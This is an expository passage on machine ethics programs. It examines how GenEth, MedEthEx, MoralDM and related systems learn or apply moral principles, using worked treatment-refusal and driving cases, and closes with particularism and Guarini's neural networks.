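- nonmaleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
- nonmaleficence is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2;
- beneficence is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

Under this rule, the doctor should try again to change the patient's mind only if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do the patient some harm or deprive him of a large benefit. The rule is sensible, and Anderson and colleagues were pleased that it gave harm more weight than lost benefit, as Ross had.

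The dilemma has 18 possible cases, and a principle learned from four of them covered the other 14. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the decision is fully autonomous in half of the 18 cases, and the principle's first condition settles all of those.

The Andersons had a good reason not to give each duty a weight and add up the scores. With positive weights, the antibiotic case requires autonomy to weigh more than four thirds as much as the other two duties combined, while the chemotherapy case requires it to weigh less than the two combined, so no set of weights fits both cases. This result depends on the scale, however. If a fully autonomous decision produced a difference of 6 instead of 3, weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 would fit all four cases.

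The antibiotic case has the same structure as Case 4, so the ethicists agreed to respect a refusal that would kill the patient. They argued that the decision concerned his own body, but nobody asked whether other people could catch his infection. MedEthEx could not have recorded the answer, because it defined nonmaleficence as preventing harm "to the patient". A doctor who entered Case 2 would therefore have to give it the same scores as Case 1, and MedEthEx would recommend accepting both refusals. Even if she broke the definition and counted the neighbours' illness under nonmaleficence, the recommendation would not change, because the first condition applies whenever the patient's decision is fully autonomous, however great the harm.

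### How GenEth describes a choice

MedEthEx worked with duties and a scale that its designers had chosen beforehand. In a later program, described by Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, the ethicist introduces duties and degrees as she enters cases. GenEth starts with none of its own, and it can handle any dilemma with two possible actions. It describes the dilemma using five kinds of object:

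- A **feature** has an integer value, positive if the action has the feature and negative if the action lacks it. Harm and respect for autonomy are examples.
- A **duty** is an obligation to maximize or minimize one feature. If the duty is to maximize, an action's score on the duty equals its score on the feature. If the duty is to minimize, the sign changes.
- An **action** is a tuple, an ordered list of integers that gives its score on each duty.
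- A **case** is the difference between two actions. A positive case is the better action's tuple minus the worse one's, and a negative case is the reverse.
- A **principle** is a list of alternatives. Each alternative sets a lower bound for the difference on every duty, and one action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet all the bounds in at least one alternative.

Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* gives the example of a robot caring for an elderly man who refuses his medicine. The robot can notify an overseer or keep quiet. Each action is scored on minimizing harm and then on respecting autonomy, so notifying scores (1, −1) and keeping quiet scores (−1, 1). If preventing harm matters more on this occasion, notifying is the better action, and the case is represented by its scores minus those for keeping quiet, (2, −2).

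The numbers describe each case in very little detail. They don't record who the patient is, which is an advantage when two cases differ only in the patient's accent. They also don't record who would suffer the harm, unless someone creates a separate duty for that.

### How GenEth learns a principle

Both programs learn by inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules that fit a set of examples. The rules must be complete (true of every positive case) and consistent (false of every negative one). GenEth starts with the lowest possible bounds, which make its principle true of every case, and raises them until the principle excludes the negative cases. If this also excludes a positive case, GenEth adds an alternative with the lowest bounds and raises those until they exclude all the negative cases but still admit at least one of the missing positive ones. It repeats this until the principle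 covers every positive case.

GenEth stops tightening a principle once it excludes the negative cases, as an example with one duty shows. Suppose the better action satisfies the duty (+1) and the worse one violates it (−1). The difference between the actions is 2 in the positive case and −2 in the negative case, where their order is reversed. A principle that required a difference of exactly 2 would fit both cases but would not cover a difference of 1. GenEth instead starts from "at least −2" and raises the bound by one to "at least −1", which is enough to exclude the negative case. Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, an earlier account of the program, point out that this bound is too loose because it also admits a difference of 0, where neither action is better. Entering ties as negative cases would raise the bound to 1. Anderson and Anderson call the program's answers on untested cases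 provisional for this reason.

Their longest example concerns a car that can take control from its driver. The ethicist ended up with five duties, to maximize the prevention of collisions, staying in lane, respect for the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and the prevention of imminent harm to persons. These are the six driving cases:

| Driving case | Right action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
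|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The driver drifts in and out of his lane on a clear road | take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The driver speeds to a hospital with a passenger | leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. A driver on his own starts to brake for a bale of hay, and a vehicle close behind would hit him | take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
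| 5. The driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. The driver is about to hit a person and hasn't begun to brake | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

For driving case 1, the ethicist identifies collisions, lane-keeping and autonomy as relevant. Leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1) and taking control scores (1, −1, −1). Subtracting the second from the first gives the positive case, (0, 0, 2), and the reverse gives the negative case, (0, 0, −2). GenEth starts with lower bounds of (−2, −2, −2), which both cases satisfy. It then raises the bound on autonomy to −1 to exclude the negative case, so the first principle is "autonomy at least −1".

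In driving case 2, this principle rejects the right action because its autonomy difference is −2, and accepts the wrong action, whose difference is 2. GenEth raises the lower bound on lane-keeping to −1 in the existing alternative to exclude the wrong action, and adds a second alternative to admit the right one. One action is now preferable to another if the differences in lane-keeping and autonomy are both at least −1, or if the difference in lane-keeping is at least 1.

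Driving case 3 introduces the duties about speed and harm, but the principle already gives the right answer, so GenEth does not change it. The bale of hay in driving case 4 requires wider scales for collisions and harm. The wrong action there, letting the driver brake, satisfies the principle's first alternative because it respects his autonomy and keeps him in lane. GenEth therefore requires harm to be at least −3 in that alternative, then adds a third alternative, "collision at least 1", so that the right action satisfies the principle.

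In this last step, taking control is better by four points on harm and by only one on collisions, yet the learned reason for it is the collision. GenEth searches for bounds that separate right answers from wrong ones, and the collision bound did so. Anderson and Anderson see a major advantage of their method in a system's ability to justify an action by citing the alternative that selected it and the cases behind that alternative. Here the justification would be that the car took over to reduce a collision, while most people would say it did so to keep somebody from being badly hurt.

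After all six cases, GenEth's principle had five alternatives:

- lane-keeping is at least 1;
- collision is at least 1;
- harm is at least 1;
- speed is at least 1 and harm at least −1;
- lane-keeping, autonomy, speed and harm are all at least −1.

The principle is complete and consistent for the six cases, but it contradicts itself in another common case, where a driver is heading straight for an object in his lane and the car could steer around it by leaving the lane. The second alternative makes taking control preferable because it is better by two points on collisions, but the first makes leaving the driver in control preferable because that is better by two points on lane-keeping. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other. If someone entered this case with the obvious answer, GenEth would have to tighten the alternative about lane-keeping, and Anderson and Anderson acknowledge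 that so few cases cannot cover every interaction between duties. Still, "consistent" here means only that the principle agrees with the cases the ethicist has entered.

### Whose harm counts

In the driving cases, the danger to a lone driver in case 4 and the danger to a pedestrian in case 6 count under the same duty. The driver's danger has the higher score, 4 against 2, perhaps because the ethicist thought the crash would be worse. The bale of hay could also put others at risk, because a rear-end collision could injure the people in the vehicle behind. But if the driver endangered only himself, the description could not show this, and any advantage of at least one point in preventing harm would be enough for the car to take over.

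MedEthEx had given autonomy the opposite priority, since a fully autonomous refusal stood even if the patient would die. The two results can be reconciled because a man who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons has made a considered decision, while a man who brakes for a bale of hay has probably panicked. But the driving cases give the driver the same autonomy scores whether or not he has thought about what he is doing, so GenEth cannot use that difference unless the ethicist enters it.

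Anderson and Anderson considered the objection that lists of numbers are too crude to describe ethical cases. A standard criticism of such lists, which they take from the computer scientist J. R. Quinlan, is that every case must use the same fixed set of properties and that rules can mention only those properties. They reply that GenEth can add features when needed, and that ethical principles don't seem to require more complicated relations between features. The distinction between risk to oneself and harm to others is a fair test of that reply, because it depends on a relation, namely whether the person who chooses is also the person who gets hurt. GenEth can handle this distinction with two duties, one for harm to the chooser and one for harm to everyone else, so the reply succeeds if the ethicist notices that both are needed.

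### GenEth's rule against contradictions

GenEth gives her some help with noticing. If two cases have the same features to the same degrees, an action cannot be right in one while the comparable action is wrong in the other. This is Hare's requirement applied to lists of numbers. GenEth compares each new case with the earlier ones, and when it finds two identical descriptions with opposite verdicts, it asks the user to do one of three things:

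- add a feature that is present in only one of the cases;
- widen the range of degrees for an existing feature, so that the two cases get different scores;
- change one of the verdicts.

Marius's mother needed her son's question to see that her verdicts clashed. GenEth finds the clash by comparing integers, with no need for revulsion.

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the rule with a dilemma about reminding patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the system can notify an overseer or leave him alone. The ethicist first entered a case in which missing the medicine would harm the patient, so notifying was right. In her next case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and leaving him alone was right. She had listed benefit as the only relevant feature, so GenEth inferred a duty to minimize benefit. When she rejected this, the program prompted her for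 another feature that would explain her verdict, and she supplied respect for autonomy.

Two later cases contradicted the one about comfort. In the first, the medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist judged that the system should notify the overseer. The existing scale gave large and small benefits the same score, so this case was identical to the one about comfort but had the opposite verdict. She widened the scale and gave the large benefit a 2. In the second, the patient would get only a small benefit but would not respond to the reminder at all. She again judged that the system should notify, because an overseer ought to know when a patient has stopped responding. This time she resolved the contradiction by adding a new feature, interaction.

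Both repairs are reasonable, and probably few ethicists would object to either. GenEth showed that something had to change, but the ethicist chose the repairs.

### Two repairs for the treatment-refusal cases

That choice can matter a great deal. Our own example uses GenEth's notation for the treatment-refusal cases and starts with two duties, in the order (respect autonomy, prevent harm). Respecting a refusal scores (1, −1) and overriding it scores (−1, 1).

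In Case 1 the doctors should respect the refusal, so the positive case is (1, −1) minus (−1, 1), which is (2, −2), and the negative case is (−2, 2). In Case 2 they should override the refusal, so the positive case is (−2, 2). No principle can fit both verdicts, however many alternatives it has, because it would have to be false of (−2, 2) in Case 1 and true of it in Case 2. GenEth would report the contradiction and prompt us to resolve it.

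We could resolve it by splitting harm according to who bears it. The duties become (respect autonomy, prevent harm to the patient, prevent harm to others). Case 1 is then (2, −2, 0) and Case 2 is (−2, 2, 2). Under one principle that fits both, an action is preferable if either of these holds:

- preventing harm to others is at least 1;
- autonomy and preventing harm to others are both at least −1.

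Or we could keep a single duty to prevent harm and give Case 2 a higher score, since an illness that may spread through a neighbourhood is worse than one that stays with the patient. Case 1 remains (2, −2) and Case 2 becomes (−2, 4). Now a principle fits if it makes an action preferable when either of these holds:

- preventing harm is at least 3;
- autonomy is at least −1 and preventing harm at least −3.

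Both principles give the stipulated verdicts on Cases 1 and 2, and GenEth's rules do not favour either repair. A designer following the Andersons' earlier practice would probably choose the higher score, because MedEthEx combined the intensity of a harm, its duration and the number of people affected into one level.

In Case 4, only the patient is at risk. Suppose his death gets the same score as the danger in Case 2. If harm is split into separate duties, respecting the refusal differs from overriding it by (2, −4, 0), which meets the second condition. Overriding meets neither condition, so the doctors should respect the refusal. If harm is a single duty, overriding differs from respecting by (−2, 4), which meets the first condition. Respecting meets neither, so the doctors should override the refusal.

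| Repair | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 4 | Verdict on Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split harm by who bears it | (2, −2, 0) | (−2, 2, 2) | (2, −4, 0) | respect |
| Score the harm in Case 2 higher | (2, −2) | (−2, 4) | (−2, 4) | override |

Consistency with past verdicts therefore leaves Case 4 open, as it did for a judge working from precedent. If we use a single duty for harm, however, Case 4 has exactly the same description as Case 2, so any principle that overrides the refusal in Case 2 must also override it in Case 4. If we split harm, principles that fit the past verdicts can differ on Case 4. We could add a third condition, "preventing harm to the patient is at least 3", and add a matching bound to the second condition. The principle would still fit Cases 1 and 2, but it would now override the refusal in Case 4.

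The verdict on Case 3 depends on what we call the new duty. If we call it "prevent harm to others", Case 3 has the same description as Case 2, and the doctors should override the refusal. If we call it "prevent harm to others who have not agreed", Case 3 looks like Case 1, and they should respect the refusal. Both names fit the verdicts on Cases 1 and 2.

The Andersons have a decent answer to this, which is to enter more cases. Their ethicists had already agreed that a doctor should accept a considered refusal even if the patient will die. If it is wrong even to ask the patient again, it is surely wrong to force the treatment on him. Entering that verdict for Case 4 after the single-duty repair would create a new contradiction with Case 2, and the obvious way to resolve it would be to split harm. GenEth also prompts users for examples that would contradict the ones it has, and a careful ethicist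 might well think of Case 4 in response.

But this corrects the principle only after someone has judged the case that exposes the mistake. A system in use may be given Case 4 before then, and it will produce a verdict with no sign that the verdict came from an arbitrary choice of how to repair the principle.

### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth's principles, Anderson and Anderson devised an Ethical Turing Test, modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Ethicists and the program respond to the same dilemmas, and the program passes if a significant number of its answers match theirs. Anderson and Anderson chose expert judgment as the standard rather than ordinary human behaviour.

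Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients about medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the system's. All five ethicists chose the system's answer on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without her answers, the score falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85%, which is still much better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two options. A more serious problem is that about 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from. Its principle must reproduce the verdicts it was given on those cases, so agreement on them tests whether other ethicists share those verdicts and is little evidence of how well the principle extends to new cases.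 The two new driving questions were also very similar to the old ones. One had a driver slightly over the speed limit, and the other had the bale of hay without the vehicle behind.

The test therefore gives good evidence that the verdicts GenEth learned from were not eccentric, and some evidence that its principles work on nearby cases. It can't show whether a principle treats analogous cases alike, because the questions were not designed as pairs that differ in one relevant respect. If the test had included only Cases 1 and 2, both of our repaired principles would have scored perfectly.

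Anderson and Anderson believed they could raise agreement by rewording the questions to make the ethical features involved clearer. That would probably work, but it would make the test less informative. An ethicist who reads a neutral description may notice something the program left out, such as whether the patient's illness is contagious. If the question directs her attention to the features the program uses, she is less likely to notice the omission, and her agreement would show only that she weighs those features as the program does.

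### Depending on ethicists to agree

The most contested domain in the test was the treatment question, the dilemma for which Anderson and colleagues had built MedEthEx in 2006. They had chosen medicine partly because ethicists agreed more there than in other areas of applied ethics. An obvious objection to the approach is that if it derives principles from agreed verdicts, it cannot derive any where experts disagree, and those are often the cases where people most want guidance.

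Anderson and Anderson accept the limitation and defend it. They argue that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. Their paper on healthcare agents adds that it would be unwise to let autonomous systems operate in a domain without a consensus. They also think disagreement is less common than it appears, because people discuss hard ethical problems more than settled ones. And they argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) repeats the argument about how machines should treat people, and *GenEth* (2018), a journal version of the work, still relies on consensus. Where ethicists do disagree, they can use GenEth to find out whether they differ over the relevant features, their degrees or their relative weights.

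Eldercare makes the defence look plausible because most decisions there are uncontroversial, but Cases 2 and 3 still arise. The Andersons put an early version of their method into a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and they imagine a future robot that makes rounds in a care home. It fetches a book for one resident, lets another put off a pill that would only make him more comfortable, and finds a nurse when he ignores a second reminder and will soon be in pain. Few ethicists would object to any of these actions. But Case 2 arises when a resident with influenza refuses her medicine and then goes down to dinner, and Case 3 arises when her friends insist on sitting with her anyway.

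A robot that follows the Andersons' advice would have to recognize such a case as unsettled and leave it to a person. GenEth's principles give it no way to do this. The program is designed to learn the most general principle it can, so that the principle covers cases no one has judged, but the principle doesn't indicate how far a new case lies from the ones the ethicists considered. Anderson and Anderson suggest that a later version might attach a probability to each part of a principle, perhaps based on how large a majority of ethicists supported the verdicts behind it. A user could then see that experts had been divided over an old case. She would still get no warning about Case 4 after the single-duty repair, because the principle would override that refusal because of Case 2, where the ethicists might have been unanimous.

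## Structural analogy and neural classification, since 2006

GenEth's lists of numbers leave out who does what to whom. Programs from Kenneth Forbus's research group at Northwestern University keep that information by describing a moral case as a set of statements about people and events. They then look for a solved case with the same structure. The philosopher Marcello Guarini instead trained a neural network on moral cases without giving it any principle.

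### How structure mapping compares two cases

The Northwestern programs use structure mapping, a theory of analogy that the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. In it, an analogy depends much more on the relations two situations share than on what their parts look like. An atom is analogous to the solar system because small things circle a large one in both, even though an electron has little else in common with a planet.

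The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) turns this theory into a program. It takes a familiar case, called the base, and a new one, called the target. Each description contains entities such as people, relations between them such as "A refuses B", and relations between whole statements such as "this causes that". SME pairs up the two descriptions under two constraints:

- An entity in one case can correspond to only one entity in the other.
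- If two statements correspond, the things they mention must correspond too.

Among the pairings that satisfy both, SME favors those that preserve a connected system of relations, such as a chain of causes. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *MoralDM*, call this preference systematicity. SME also gives each pairing a similarity score, adjusted for the size of the description. Finally, it finds statements in the base that connect to the matched part but have no counterpart in the target, and proposes the missing counterparts. These proposals, called candidate inferences, are guesses, and some will be false.

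Our example uses Case 1 as the base and Case 2 as the target. The patient in Case 1 is Adam, the patient in Case 2 is Ben, and Carol is one of Ben's neighbours.

| Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|
| Adam refuses the treatment | Ben refuses the treatment |
| Adam's refusal causes harm to Adam | Ben's refusal causes harm to Ben |
| | Ben's refusal causes harm to Carol |
| The doctor should respect Adam's refusal | |

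Adam is both the person who chooses and the only victim. Case 2 has two victims, Ben and Carol, and SME can match Adam with only one of them. Matching him with Carol would align one harm but lose the refusal, because Carol hasn't refused anything. Ben is the better match, which leaves Carol with no counterpart.

SME then proposes that the doctor should respect Ben's refusal, which is the wrong verdict. Carol's illness lowers the similarity score a little but doesn't stop the inference. Candidate inferences carry statements from the base to the target, and Carol appears only in the target, so SME doesn't treat extra facts in the new case as objections.

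When the comparison is reversed, with Case 2 as the solved case, SME proposes both that the doctor should override Adam's refusal and that the refusal harms a third person. A program can reject the match if the description of Case 1 includes the fact that nobody else is at risk, because that contradicts the second proposal. Without that fact, the program accepts the mistaken verdict.

The solved case needs a reason as well as a verdict to block the first inference. Suppose Case 1 records that the doctor should respect the refusal because it harms nobody else. SME would carry that reason over to Case 2, where it is false, and a program that checked it would discard the match. But somebody has to think of recording what is absent from Case 1, and the exact wording determines the result for Case 3. "Harms nobody else" blocks the analogy between Case 1 and Case 3, while "harms nobody who has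 not agreed" allows it. Case 4 has the same relations as Case 1, so the verdict "respect" carries over unless the recorded reason includes the fact that the illness isn't fatal.

Structure mapping can distinguish risk to oneself from harm to others without a special feature, because it represents whether the person who acts is also the one who bears the consequences. This improves on a single harm score, but it doesn't make the program treat the distinction as morally relevant.

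### MoralDM's rules and analogies

The group built its first moral program, MoralDM, to predict what people would say about a dilemma. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes one about a famine. A convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. Sending it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most participants in the original psychology study would not divert it.

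Psychologists attribute such answers to protected values, also called sacred values, which people refuse to trade for anything else. These values concern actions more than outcomes. Someone who believes killing is wrong may refuse to cause a death even when refusing leads to more deaths.

MoralDM starts from a description in simplified English, which another program translates into logic with some human help. It adds up the lives that each choice would save and subtracts the lives it would cost. Diverting the convoy scores 900 and doing nothing scores −900. MoralDM then works out whether the two scores are close, using a tolerance *k* between 0 and 1. Scores A and B are close if

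|A − B| ≤ *k* × max(|A|, |B|).

A sacred value raises *k*, so that larger differences count as close. This is meant to reproduce how people become less sensitive to numbers when such a value is at stake. Dehghani and colleagues report that in the famine case *k* rises from 0 to 1 and the scores then count as close. The formula as printed doesn't give that result, because the scores differ by 1,800 and the tolerance at *k* = 1 is only 900. Presumably the program calculates something slightly different.

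Two modules then work in parallel. One applies rules. It picks the choice with the higher score unless a sacred value is involved and the scores are close. In that case, it picks the choice that doesn't violate the sacred value, so the convoy goes to the first camp.

The other module uses SME to compare the dilemma with every solved case in memory. It discards weak matches, as well as cases whose scores are close together when the dilemma's are far apart, or the reverse. It then selects the choice that most of the remaining cases support. A suitable precedent for the famine is a road safety dilemma in which moving funds to another area would save 200 lives there but lose 50 in the first. The stored decision was to leave the funds where they were, so the analogy supports leaving the convoy alone.

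If only one module reaches an answer, MoralDM uses it. If they disagree, the rules win.

On 12 dilemmas from one psychology study, MoralDM matched the participants' usual choice in 11. The rules alone matched it in eight and analogy alone in 11. One dilemma on which the rules failed concerned Israeli settlements, because MoralDM had no rule for inferring that Israelis might regard the land as sacred. Analogy compensated for the missing rule by using other cases, such as one in which a nature preserve was sacred. MoralDM lacked this piece of knowledge even though it had 1.2 million facts about everyday life, which gives some support to Atkinson and Bench-Capon's doubts about common-sense knowledge.

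The analogy module also gave wrong answers 18% to 25% of the time, depending on the size of the library, when Dehghani and colleagues tested it with every possible library drawn from eight solved cases. In one of the separate set of four dilemmas in *MoralDM*, analogy gave the wrong answer and the rules gave the right one, so it was sensible to let the rules override analogy there.

Always giving rules priority over precedents has a drawback, because a precedent can never correct a bad rule. Suppose someone gave MoralDM a rule against treating people by force and stored Case 2 with the verdict "override". In the next contagion case, the precedent would support overriding the refusal, but the rule would forbid it. MoralDM would follow the rule, and its procedure has no step for checking whether the stored verdict or the rule should change.

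### Eight dilemmas in four confusable pairs

In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus (2015) reversed the priority of rules and analogy. Their version of MoralDM uses rules only to establish some facts about each dilemma, then decides by analogy. They also chose dilemmas that make analogy difficult. In one, a bomb in a restaurant will kill nine guests unless somebody throws it onto the patio, where it will kill one. In a matching case, somebody can save the nine by throwing one guest onto the bomb. The two cases are nearly identical, including the numbers, but people generally accept the first action and reject the second.

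Blass and Forbus explain this with the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but forbids it as the means. The death on the patio is a side effect because it saves nobody, whereas the guest on the bomb saves the others by absorbing the blast. Blass and Forbus acknowledge that some psychological findings don't fit the principle, but it accounts for the verdicts in their eight dilemmas. The dilemmas form four pairs, each with one acceptable case and one unacceptable case. For any dilemma, three of the other seven therefore have the same verdict, and four, including the other case in its pair, have the opposite one.

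Comparing a new case with everything in memory would take far too long for a memory as large as a person's, so Blass and Forbus tested three quicker methods against an exhaustive search. The quicker methods use a program called MAC/FAC, which first makes a rough comparison of the contents of cases and passes up to three to SME. They differ in what MAC/FAC searches:

- the solved cases themselves;
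- generalizations, which a program called SAGE builds by merging similar cases;
- the generalizations and the cases together.

SAGE records how often each fact occurs among the cases it has merged, and SME ignores rare facts. If several cases share a causal pattern but only one involves a bomb, SME soon ignores the bomb.

Every method then applies a consistency check. For example, if the new dilemma is about throwing the bomb and the program retrieves the one about throwing a guest, SME infers that the death on the patio is the means of saving the nine. This contradicts the facts the program already has, so it discards the match and tries the next. If no matches remain, it searches the library once more without the rejected cases, and if that also fails, it returns no answer. On these eight dilemmas, the check prevented wrong answers, though a method could still fail to answer.

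Blass and Forbus tested each dilemma with every possible library drawn from the other seven. Generalizations matched the exhaustive search exactly at every library size. With all seven cases available, both methods answered every dilemma, as did the method that combined generalizations with cases. Searching the cases alone answered 75%, leaving two of the eight dilemmas unanswered, though it had answered close to 100% with four cases. Each retrieval returned only a few cases. In a larger library, more of these could be misleading, and the program sometimes stopped before it reached a good one.

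The other improvements with library size are easier to explain, because a program can't answer unless its library contains at least one of the three matching cases. We calculate that a random library of one case contains a match 43% of the time, a library of two 71%, of three 89% and of four 97%, and any larger library always contains one. The charts in the supplement to Blass and Forbus's *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* show that one match was nearly always enough for every method. So accuracy would have risen with library size even if the programs had learned nothing from the extra cases.

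### What the eight dilemmas can show

The experiment gives good evidence about retrieval. Using generalizations took fewer checks to find a usable precedent than the other quick methods, and it worked despite the misleading twin. The experiment doesn't show whether this would hold in a library of thousands of cases.

The result is much weaker evidence that a program can discover which differences are morally relevant. Blass and Forbus say that their system followed double effect without being given the principle explicitly. Nobody wrote "do not use harm as a means", but a rule determined whether the harm in each dilemma was a means or a side effect. Each solved case then listed this fact among the reasons the right choice was right. The lists for the two bomb cases differed only in that item and the choice it supported. The consistency check could therefore reject any precedent that differed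 from the new dilemma in whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

The designers also adjusted the descriptions slightly by hand, for example to say that passengers die when a trolley hits their bus. They left out their other dilemmas because the right answer to each was to do nothing, so a program could have scored well by always doing nothing. That was a good reason, but it left a test with one principle and eight cases. Blass and Forbus call the results preliminary.

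The library would not help with the treatment-refusal cases either. Ben doesn't use Carol's illness as a means to anything, so the fact that separates the two bomb cases is the same in Case 1 and Case 2. A designer would have to add a rule for determining who bears the harm and whether they agreed to it, and she would then have supplied the relevant difference herself.

In their supplement, Blass and Forbus describe a self-driving car that is about to hit a child who has run into the road. The car can avoid him only by going off a cliff and killing its passenger. They argue that the car should do what its passenger would want, unless the passenger is a criminal or a psychopath, because decent people might disagree about the choice. However, a passenger who chooses the cliff accepts a risk to himself, while one who chooses the road harms a child who has not agreed to it. Respect for the passenger's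 values may justify the first choice, but justifying the second requires a further argument about what he may impose on a child.

### From analogies to learned rules

*Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning* (Blass and Forbus, 2023) later tested the group's tools on 100 real Illinois cases of assault, battery and trespass. A court had found somebody liable in 71 of them. The programs received simplified descriptions of the cases in logic and had to work out who had wronged whom by doing what. The table shows how many cases three of the methods got right on the first attempt, under the stricter marking scheme.

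| Method | Liable (71 cases) | Not liable (29 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct analogy to cases and generalizations | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Analogy to generalizations of liable cases, with no missing facts allowed | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| Rules extracted from those generalizations | 23 | 24 | 47 |

Rules scored highest. The program builds each rule from a generalization of liable cases, using the facts that most of those cases share as the rule's conditions. The scores slightly overstate the rules' lead, because a program that failed to derive liability got credit whenever the court had found none, so a set of rules that never applied to any case would have scored 29.

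Direct analogy's score rose from 17 to 46 when the program could check its answer against the court's and try up to six matches, so a useful precedent was often near the top of the list. This is encouraging for work on retrieval, but a judge deciding a new case has no existing answer to help her choose the right precedent.

The group's recent work on norms relies even less on analogy. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) describes a program that extracts norms from sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus". It stores each norm as a frame with slots for the behaviour, the context, whether the behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible, and how common it is. A behaviour can be common even though most people think it wrong, as with cheating.

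When several people give their views, the program combines them using Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. The theory lets the program assign support to a set of answers without dividing that support among them. Olson and Forbus imagine a child in a restaurant who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor, and nobody objects. The child has learned that throwing shells is either optional or obligatory, but not which.

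This handles disagreement about one behaviour in one context but doesn't carry a verdict from one context to another. In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) give the example of a program that has learned not to smoke in a house and should infer that it also shouldn't smoke in a coffee shop. They leave that inference to future work, although structure mapping was built to make this kind of inference.

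They were more worried that a program would learn bad norms from people. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, had argued that a program which learns its norms only from other people is right only by luck. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began repeating abuse within hours of its public release. The 2023 program therefore starts with five fixed principles. Four forbid harming people, treating them unfairly, limiting their freedom and blocking their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping others.

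If a principle forbids something, the program infers that every more specific form of it is also forbidden, in every context. For example, because harming an agent is impermissible and kicking a dog is a way of harming an agent, no amount of testimony can make the program treat kicking a dog as acceptable. Olson and Forbus tested this by training the program on an "Inverted World", where people say it is obligatory to hit others and to talk back to teachers. They report that the version with principles still judged moral cases correctly and picked up the local conventions.

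In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) continues this line of work with a method for detecting and resolving conflicts between the norms that one person states. The method draws on defeasible reasoning, in which later information can overturn a conclusion.

Fixed principles make a program consistent in one respect, because it can't give two kickings different verdicts if it recognizes both as harm. The treatment-refusal cases still cause a problem, because the harm principle, as printed, doesn't say that the victim must be someone other than the person acting. If refusing treatment counts as harming, Adam's refusal is as impermissible as Ben's, and forcing treatment on Adam is also impermissible because it limits his freedom. The program would need either a narrower definition of harm or a way to rank the two principles, and that ranking would have to be different in Case 2.

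### Particularism

A rule that forbids harm in every context assumes that harm always counts against an action. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects this kind of assumption. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he defends particularism, mainly by arguing that a feature that counts in favor of an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count against the action.

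Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him. Dancy says that if you then discover he stole it from the library, you have no reason to return it to him, not even one that the library's claim outweighs. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an action, but the pleasure a torturer takes in his work makes the torture worse.

Dancy goes further than Kagan, who wanted a theory of how features interact. He thinks there may be no such theory to find, and that a good moral judge doesn't need one. Such a judge looks closely at the case at hand and sees what matters there.

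Particularism would undermine much of the work described so far. A factor, by definition, always favours the same side. GenEth's duties also have a fixed direction, since more respect for autonomy never makes an action less preferable. If Dancy is right, a program using such features could get every past case right and then fail on a new one in which a feature favours the opposite side. The agreement in Case 3 might be such a feature. It normally supports respecting the patient's refusal, but if he obtained it by paying poor lodgers to sit with him, someone might reasonably think it counts against doing so.

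In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith asked how, on Dancy's view, anybody learns to make moral judgments. People learn moral terms from a limited number of examples and then mostly agree in applying them to new cases. The three philosophers argued that this would be impossible unless right actions shared a pattern, which a principle could describe. Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn from cases without relying on principles.

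### Guarini's neural networks

Guarini took up the suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, a program shows the network an example, compares its output with the correct answer, and changes the connections slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network may also give good answers to cases outside the training set.

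Guarini trained a simple recurrent network on short descriptions, labelled acceptable or unacceptable, in which one person kills another or allows him to die. Each description also gave a motive, such as self-defence or money, and some gave a consequence, such as saving innocent lives. The network processed each description piece by piece, keeping a trace of the earlier pieces. It learned to give plausible verdicts on a variety of cases outside the training set.

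Nobody had given the network a principle, and it didn't store one explicitly. The experiment supports Dancy to the extent that it shows a system can extend verdicts to new cases without consulting a stated rule, at least when the cases are described in a small, tidy vocabulary. It doesn't show that the verdicts are right, since the network got its standard of correctness from the labels.

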